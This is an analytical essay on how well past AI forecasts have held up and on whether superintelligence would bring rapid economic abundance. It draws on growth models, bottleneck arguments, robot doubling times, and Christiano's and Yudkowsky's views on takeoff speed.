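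The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the growth of computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2020 and machines to pass for human in conversation by about 2030, according to a review on the website Fourmilab. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

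| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Machine that passes for human | About 2030 | Still open |

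The economist John Quiggin was unconvinced by Kurzweil's book in *Singularity draft review* (2005). He reposted the review in 2012, and again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". His charge is that the predicted date moves back as fast as we approach it.

This describes the field better than it describes Kurzweil, whose date for human-level AI has hardly changed in two decades. It also fits the experts on the LEAP panel, whose median date for AGI is 24 years away, but not the many forecasters who now expect superintelligence or something close to it by 2030. Forecasts with closer dates have also been wrong, such as Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

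Quiggin's review is mostly about economics. He reckoned that computing might become about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, and that the economic effect would depend on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in the amount of computing people buy when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, a thousandfold fall in price multiplies total spending on computing by 1000^(ε − 1). With an elasticity of 0.8, spending falls by three-quarters, and computing becomes a nearly free good that adds little to growth. Spending quadruples if the elasticity is 1.2, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. Growth is steady and ordinary only if the elasticity is very close to 1.

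In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above 1, and he would not rule out a few years of 70% growth. No such boom followed. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he writes that the elasticity has stayed close to 1 for decades. He now leans slightly towards expecting AI to transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unchanged.

Sceptics can extrapolate badly too. Quiggin took only one part of Kurzweil's case seriously, the trend in computing, including chip speed, which he thought showed no sign of slowing. But clock speeds had already stopped rising. When Quiggin reposted the review in *Singularity review repost* (2012), a commenter, John Mashey, pointed out that they had been stuck near 3 gigahertz since about 2002, when doubling every two years would have brought them to 90 or 100. Computing still got cheaper because the number of transistors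 on a chip kept growing.

### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, which included questions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that occurred. The three tests listed after the Olympiad cover competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension.

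| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But improvements in the same language models probably drove all four. If we count them as a single surprise and compare the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the evidence favours the experts' view by only about 2.5 to 1.

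The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected $3.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply extending the existing trend.

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

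Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

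He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also expected low scores to rise by a steady number of percentage points, when they tend to multiply. A score that starts at 2% and gains two points every six months reaches 10% after two years, but one that doubles every six months reaches 32%.

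Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, however. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a math test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points but overestimated the result on a programming test, SWE-Bench Verified, by seven. The respondents were unusual in that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, which leaves less room for surprises.

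Forecasters have also been too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, and a one in five chance that it would be above about 40 hours. Todd estimates that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 40 hours by May.

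AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders. By August, it had graded five high-profile predictions about AI, four of them as misses. One miss was the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude did pass 90% at Anthropic itself, but the company's figure is for September 2026, so Todd would call the prediction roughly right but late. The ledger also selects the most high-profile predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

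### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 gradable predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
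| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is a very good result for a story that Kokotajlo offered as one way things might go. He foresaw roughly how much computing power the largest training runs would use in 2024. His technical claims did better than his claims about society, and where he was wrong about AI's abilities, he tended to be too cautious. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't come, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had guessed. The grading is rough, since one person did it in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell quickly the further ahead he looked, from 78% of claims fully right for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

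A bigger worry is that Kokotajlo may have been lucky. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we remember his essay partly because its predictions held up. His second scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because people have followed it since it came out.

For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A development that took twice as long as predicted, for example, was moving at 50% of the scenario's pace. They used these estimates to reach their February figure of about 65%. In a later note they revised it to about 75%, using data up to July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes eighteen and a half months, and at 90% it takes a little over thirteen.

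Individual measures varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were far behind. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI's speedup of research was also behind, although by November Lifland's group thought it was five months ahead of the scenario.

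The grade also depends on awkward choices about how to average the predictions and what to compare them with. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% instead of 65%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace in their original chart, but that chart contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, the figure is 104%.

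An outsider's *AI 2027 Tracker* showed broadly similar results in April 2026. Of 53 predictions, 27 were confirmed, ahead or on track, four were behind, and the rest were just starting to show or too early to test. Naam is much harsher, finding the scenario's task lengths more than 100 times too long when compared with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. The high grades therefore apply mostly to test scores, revenue and computing power, and much less to messy work inside companies.

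### Forecasts of economic effects

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue even more consistently than AI test scores. The figures below are annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (median in Epoch AI's survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
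| Largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The people in Epoch AI's survey expected far more from AI than most, but even their forecasts were too low by almost half. Todd may be the exception, since he expected $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks that could be too high.

Predictions about jobs have instead overestimated AI's effects. AI Forecast Ledger lists among its misses Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve only modest credit, because the same forecast would have been right in every earlier year. The lack of a large effect is also compatible with AI companies' surprisingly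 high revenue. Sales of $100 billion a year are about 0.3% of US GDP, so these companies can beat every revenue forecast for some time before national figures change much.

### Does a good record carry over to superintelligence?

Williams thinks the record on AI's abilities favours the people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. That seems right, and it should make us doubt confident claims that AI won't pass some test by some date. It is harder to tell how past errors should change today's forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's test scores, which suggests an earlier date, but predictions of superintelligence, from Simon's to Musk's, have usually been too early, which suggests a later one.

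Forecasters' accuracy so far does little to settle this. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

The recent record also covers only one period, in which language models improved very quickly. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look wise in such a period, just as someone who always expects share prices to rise looks wise in a boom. Predictions of fast progress over the next five years could turn out to be right or wrong.

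A more relevant question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups expected that he wouldn't.

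## Would superintelligence bring abundance, and how fast?

Superintelligence could bring abundance within a decade or two without contradicting economic theory. Most economists expect much slower progress, because an economy also depends on factories, land, permits and people, which may not speed up just because intellectual work becomes cheap. Those who expect rapid abundance and those who don't use similar models but disagree about which numbers to put into them.

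People at AI companies predict very different amounts of abundance. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who says AI could push economic growth to roughly 10–15% a year. They also cite a post by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that told people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Elon Musk endorsed the post, and Moll and Imas take "doublings" to mean growth of 100% a year.

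Ten years of growth at Amodei's upper figure would make an economy four times as large, while ten yearly doublings would make it a thousand times as large. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think there could be enough "to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%.

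### Growth with machines alone

Today a country can't get rich quickly just by building more machines. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven, but a twentieth would stand idle because nobody would be free to use it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means machines, buildings, software and other things people make to produce more. If machines could also do the bakers' work, a second set of ovens and robots would bake as much bread as the first. Output could then grow as fast as capital, without more workers.

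How fast that is depends on three numbers:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose a fully automated economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year, roughly the ratio in rich countries now. It saves 25% of its output and invests the $25 in new machines, while 5% of the old capital, or $15, wears out. Capital therefore grows by $10, or 3.3%, and output grows at the same rate. If the machines were so productive that $100 of capital produced $100 a year, the economy would still invest $25 but lose only $5 to wear. It would grow by 20% a year and double in less than four years.

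| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 33 cents | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| $1 | 20% | 45% |
| $2 | 45% | 95% |
| $4.20 | 100% | 205% |

The first row is a reason for caution about the more optimistic forecasts. Even if machines replaced every worker, growth would rise only from about 2% to 3.3% unless the machines were also much more productive for their cost, or people saved far more. For the economy to double every year at today's saving rate, machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in under three months. Faster depreciation would also slow growth. If the new capital were mostly AI chips that became obsolete in five years, depreciation would be 20% a year, and the 20% growth in the second row would fall to 5%.

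Moll and Imas get a growth explosion from a more elaborate version of this undergraduate economics model, and they accept that such an explosion is entirely possible in theory. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that explosive growth doesn't require full automation in a larger simulation called GATE. Growth in that simulation may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50–70% of them.

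### How one slow task holds back the rest

Suppose an economy produces things with two equally important tasks, design and construction, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, which makes them hard to replace with each other. If *x* is the amount of design and *y* the amount of construction, output is

Y = 1 / (½/x + ½/y)

With one unit each of design and construction, output is 1. If AI makes design unlimited, ½/*x* falls to zero and output doubles to 2. More or better designs can't raise it further, because people still have to do the building. If every designer retrains as a builder, construction doubles too and output reaches at most 4.

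The ceiling depends on how much of the economy's work becomes unlimited and how hard it is to replace the rest. Each share in the table is based on what people now spend on that work, and the table doesn't account for retraining.

| Share of work that becomes unlimited | Maximum output, elasticity 0.5 | Maximum output, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
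| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

In the middle column, most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks. This is the main argument of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He calls the slow tasks "weak links" and thinks growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Computers can invert a matrix, a large grid of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones's example of a weak link is the rubber seal that failed in cold weather in 1986, causing the space shuttle Challenger to break apart, though the shuttle's other parts were among the most advanced in the world.

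*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes evidence that productivity has grown far less than computing power. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over the same period, US growth stayed at around 2% a year, as it had for the previous century, so output per person only about tripled.

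The comparison is a good reason not to judge the economy by one impressive number. But those computers improved at a narrow set of tasks, mostly arithmetic and moving data, and people still did nearly everything else. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at virtually all cognitive work, so it would remove far more of the links at once. The history of computing fits the first row of the table, while superintelligence might put us near the second.

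Bottlenecks also become more important as everything else improves. When design costs almost nothing, people spend almost nothing on it, so further improvements in design hardly affect total output. The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern in services such as live music, which get relatively more expensive as factories improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded from it in 2017 that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Restrepo, in a chapter on growth after AGI, separates bottleneck work from supplementary work, which people may value but growth doesn't require. He assumes computing systems can eventually do all the bottleneck work, and the amount of computing then becomes the limit.

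In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) gives their answer as about half. At a given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If a machine improves by 4% a year and a person by 1%, after thirty years the machine is 3.2 times as productive as it was at the start, and the person 1.3 times. Automating a task therefore raises productivity gradually, over decades, even if the machine is no better than the person at first.

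Their results depend heavily on assumptions about the future. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, in which machines improve at every task as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

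### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas set out in September 2026 what would have to be true for growth to reach double digits soon. They list five assumptions and argue that all of them need to hold:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that get automated.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
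5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. But some are linked, since an AI that can automate most of the economy can probably automate most research too. The list may also be stricter than necessary. The fully automated economy with a ratio of 1 grew by 20% a year without any research, though someone would first have to invent machines that productive.

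The assumption about spending is the least obvious. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their income in what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value comes from the human who provides it. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* lists teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance as examples. Farming employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, because people who had enough food spent their extra income on other things. *The task is not the job* also describes an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the extra amount people would pay for an exclusive good fell by half when a machine had made it. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy observes that people still watch each other play chess, although computers have long been much better at it.

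Suppose output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and output of human services by 1%. If people divide their spending equally between them, the economy grows by 15.5%. If they spend four-fifths on human services, it grows by 6.8%. In both cases, the supply of automated goods doubles every two and a half years. Trammell identified this problem with GDP as a measure of prosperity. A shift towards human services is a good reason to expect GDP to grow more slowly, but that slowdown is a poor reason to expect less abundance. Scarce physical inputs are a stronger reason. If land for housing is scarce, cheaper building work can push up the price of the land, and a family may be no better able to afford a home.

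Investment could fail even if the technology works. A firm won't build a second robot factory unless it expects to sell what the factory makes, and workers who have lost their wages can't buy much. Owners of capital could buy the goods instead, or the government could redistribute some of their income, but neither happens automatically. The worry about cyber incidents follows from Jones's weak links, because an attacker only has to break one link to break the chain. Jones points out that weak links could therefore delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system.

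Moll and Imas think growth of 4–5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. They suspect that people in AI generalise from the very rapid changes they see in software engineers' work.

Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which the parties agreed to in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They put up $60,000 in total, against $40,000 from Moll and $200,000 from Andrew Ho. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough.

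At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning. They probably need to think their chance is higher than that to take the bet, because they would collect their winnings when everyone is getting richer and an extra dollar matters less. The bet doesn't test Amodei's promise very well, since growth could reach 12% in 2032 and Moll would still win.

### From a tenth of a percentage point to 15%

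The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. He multiplies three fractions, which Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* rounds: AI can affect about a fifth of American work tasks, firms can profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, and they save around 27% on each. This gives a productivity gain of 1.35% over a decade, or a little over 0.1 percentage points a year.

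The arithmetic is correct, but the result is extremely sensitive to its inputs. If AI affects half of all tasks, firms automate four-fifths of those and the saving is 50%, the same formula gives 20% over the decade, or 1.8 points a year. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in the same year and reached a very different conclusion. Acemoglu's inputs described the AI of that time, when GPT-4o could handle software tasks of about five minutes. He didn't try to cover superintelligence, so his estimate is better read as applying to the AI of that time than as a forecast of what superintelligence would do.

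*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole range with one model, built for Anthropic. The model runs to 2030, when economic growth without AI would be 2%.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks AI has changed | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
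| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The first row is the share of work tasks AI can do multiplied by the share of those tasks people use it for. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the economy's work tasks and people use it for 60% of those, so the row shows 30%. Ability and adoption therefore count equally. If an AI could do every cognitive task but offices used it for only a tenth of the work, the economic effect would be closer to the modest scenario than to the extreme one.

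Bottlenecks evidently don't rule out double-digit growth for a year or two. The model uses an elasticity of 0.5, as in the worked example, and has no robots, but growth still reaches 15.4% because so much work moves to AI so quickly. That would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet. Such growth might not last, because AI will eventually run out of cognitive tasks to take over. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because the model can't represent rapid progress in robotics, and they give no probabilities for the scenarios.

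The extreme scenario doesn't bring abundance in the sense of a widely shared rise in living standards, either. Compared with a path without AI, workers' total income is almost the same, while income from capital is 81% higher. Pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and about a third higher in other jobs, such as construction. GDP is 21% higher than without AI if firms have difficulty expanding capital such as chips and buildings, and 43% higher if they can get as much as they want at the usual price.

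Automated research has little effect in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical work still holds back research and ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion before 2030 would consider that missing feedback the most important part.

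They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. Of those surveyed, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% thought it never would.

### Machines that build machines

An obvious reply is that superintelligence could remove all these bottlenecks. If construction limits growth, it could design robots that do the building and also build more robots. Machines alone would then be enough for growth again.

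MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that abundance would begin with research. They estimate that the number of AI researchers companies could run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run each one falls tenfold and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should grow very fast, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If that progress expanded the economy as much as a past century did, at about 2% growth a year, the economy would have to grow 22% a year for a decade.

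They don't expect every field to speed up equally. Mathematics and computer science should speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics less, because they need slow or expensive experiments. But they think faster research would probably lead to an explosive expansion of industry, which people at Forethought call an industrial explosion. This expansion could begin before good robots exist. An AI could first manage human workers, telling someone with no training which part to fit next and checking the result through a camera. Those workers could build robots, which could gradually take over the work.

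How fast abundance arrives depends mostly on how long robots and factories take to build copies of themselves and of the mines and power stations they rely on. Suppose the world has a million robots, each as useful as one worker. They need about twelve doublings to match the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. That would take twelve years if each doubling takes a year, or one year if each takes a month. After six yearly doublings there would be 64 million robots, less than 2% of the human workforce, so even explosive growth could add little to what people already do for years.

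Nobody knows which doubling time is realistic. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an essay for Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it is to build particular things. It proposes that researchers pick a technology, define it exactly, state what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimate how long development would take. It suggests starting with a billion AIs that match top human experts. If those could build something within a few years, a superintelligence surely could too.

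Damon Binder has made the only known public attempt to design a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that it could double in a matter of weeks. This is much better evidence than the common comparison with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, because Binder's design specifies what has to be built. But the design would need panels that take far less energy to make than today's. A panel now takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so today's panels couldn't double in weeks by powering their own production.

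Plans of this kind sometimes turn out well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples and that the record might look much worse with all the failed attempts included. Tsiolkovsky's case also supports both sides of the argument about abundance, because he was right about the physics but proving it took four decades of engineering. Superintelligence might greatly shorten the thinking involved, but engineers also spent those decades building and testing engines, some of which exploded.

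### Robots and laboratories

Robots still struggle with ordinary household tasks, as LeCun points out, and building other robots is much harder. Each step also has to go right nearly every time. A robot that fails at one step in 25 completes ten steps in a row only two-thirds of the time, and building a car takes thousands of steps.

Robots may improve quickly, since AI also looked bad at writing software a few years ago. But a robot can't practise in the real world as easily as a program can practise on code. Simulations help only to the extent that they model friction, loose cables and soft materials accurately.

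Laboratory capacity can also limit the gains from faster thinking. A laboratory might be able to test ten hypotheses a month and have researchers who come up with ten. If AI helps them come up with thirty, they can pick the ten best to test, but they won't make discoveries three times as fast. A superintelligence might relieve this bottleneck without more laboratory space, by choosing hypotheses much better than people do or by predicting some results well enough to skip the test.

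### Why economists and technologists still disagree

More discussion doesn't seem to bring forecasts closer together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses the 2022 forecasting tournament, where participants also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. Participants then read one another's arguments and were rewarded for predicting what the other side would say. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

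The magazine's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with. Someone who has spent a career studying 150 years of steady 2% growth needs much more evidence to expect 20% than someone who has watched AI models repeatedly exceed expectations. Two people can learn the same thing from new evidence and still be far apart. If the evidence triples the odds of explosive growth, a person who started at 2.5% ends up at 7%, and a person who started at 25% ends up at 50%.

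The historical record doesn't settle whether superintelligence would bring rapid growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy agreed that growth has accelerated before and that some East Asian countries have grown at double-digit rates for years. He thought this gave some reason to expect such growth again. But those countries were catching up with richer ones by adopting existing technology, and nobody attributes their growth to a sudden supply of intelligence.

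The elasticity of substitution may be the most important number in dispute, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates fall on both sides of one. A single human task can limit the whole economy's output if the elasticity is below one, but if it is above one, plentiful machine work can make up for any shortage of human work, and output has no ceiling. The estimates come from economies in which people did most of the work, so they may not apply to one in which machines do. Economists can measure other inputs much sooner, such as how many firms use AI and how much time it saves them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that we can already test predictions that follow from the forecasts' main assumptions.

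People who expect superintelligence don't always expect explosive economic growth, and some who expect explosive growth doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to explode, but not the economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, took the opposite position in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*. They rejected an intelligence explosion and expected AGI only after 2045, but were convinced that the economy would grow explosively once machines could do the work.

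## Which would come first?

If superintelligence arrives by 2030, it will almost certainly come before abundance, because incomes have too little time to rise first. Average income would have to grow by 26% a year just to double between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. Doubling is a low bar for abundance, since average income in the United States has doubled almost five times since 1776 and plenty of Americans still can't easily afford a home.

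| Superintelligence arrives at the start of | Yearly growth that would double income first |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 100% |
| 2030 | 26% |
| 2035 | 9.1% |
| 2040 | 5.5% |
| 2050 | 3.1% |

Much of the disagreement about order is therefore a disagreement about dates. If AGI arrives in 2050, the LEAP experts' median date, income would double before then if growth were only about a percentage point higher than today's. But people also disagree about how AI will develop along the way. Some expect machines well short of superintelligence to make the world much richer, and others expect the economy to change little until very powerful systems exist.

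### Christiano's prediction

Christiano (2018) made the best-known prediction about the order in *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. He also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41%). World output now takes about 25 years to double.

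Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although it could be over within a decade. AI Impacts points out that Nick Bostrom had used the same phrase for a change lasting decades or centuries.

His reason is that a somewhat worse version of an invention is easier to make than the full version, so somebody makes it first. An AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would still be extremely valuable. Companies would use it, and output would grow almost as fast as with a superintelligence. People would then see the change coming and could practise on weaker systems.

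Christiano's prediction compares two rates of growth and doesn't mention superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2028, but factories and permits hold annual growth down to 5% for years, and it reaches 19% only in the 2040s and 100% in the 2050s. The prediction would be correct, even though superintelligence came long before abundance. The prediction settles which comes first only if very powerful AI makes output double every year almost as soon as it exists, and the bottlenecks in the economy are a good reason to doubt that.

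Christiano's 2018 prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one is hard to reconcile with superintelligence arriving very soon. If output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2026 and first doubles within a year in 2028, the earlier four-year doubling requires growth of 83% in 2027. If the first one-year doubling comes in 2030, it requires 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 Christiano gave a one in three chance of a superintelligence within a year. If one does arrive by then, either his 2018 prediction is wrong or it will take years for the superintelligence to show up in output.

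### How steady progress can look sudden

Progress in AI could also be perfectly smooth and still break the prediction, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. People's output stays constant at 1, and AI's output *a* grows by a factor *g* every year. The total doubles within a year once

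1 + *ag* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2)

| AI output grows each year | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Twice human output | 2.9 times |
| 3-fold | Equal to human output | 1.98 times |
| 4-fold | Half of human output | 1.5 times |
| 10-fold | An eighth of human output | 1.1 times |

The dividing line is roughly a tripling each year, because a little growth in people's own output would raise the second row above 2. In the bottom row, AI's output grows by the same factor every year, but the total barely changes before it rises sharply.

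A reply to the post, evidently from Christiano, raised the estimated chance that the prediction fails from 30% to 40–50%, with near misses making up most of that chance. The reply also argues for expecting earlier gains because AI and people often produce more together than separately. For example, a model that drafts contracts well but can't tell when the other side is bluffing is of little use alone but can help a lawyer a lot, so it can add to output years before it replaces anyone. Another commenter thinks this effect is small enough to ignore.

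### Could output stay flat until the end?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, expects economic output to be a poor warning of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's account of his debate with Christiano, reports that this is partly because of regulation, because an AI may be able to drive years before governments allow it on the road. Yudkowsky seriously suggests that AI may end the world while ordinary people are still waiting to buy self-driving cars.

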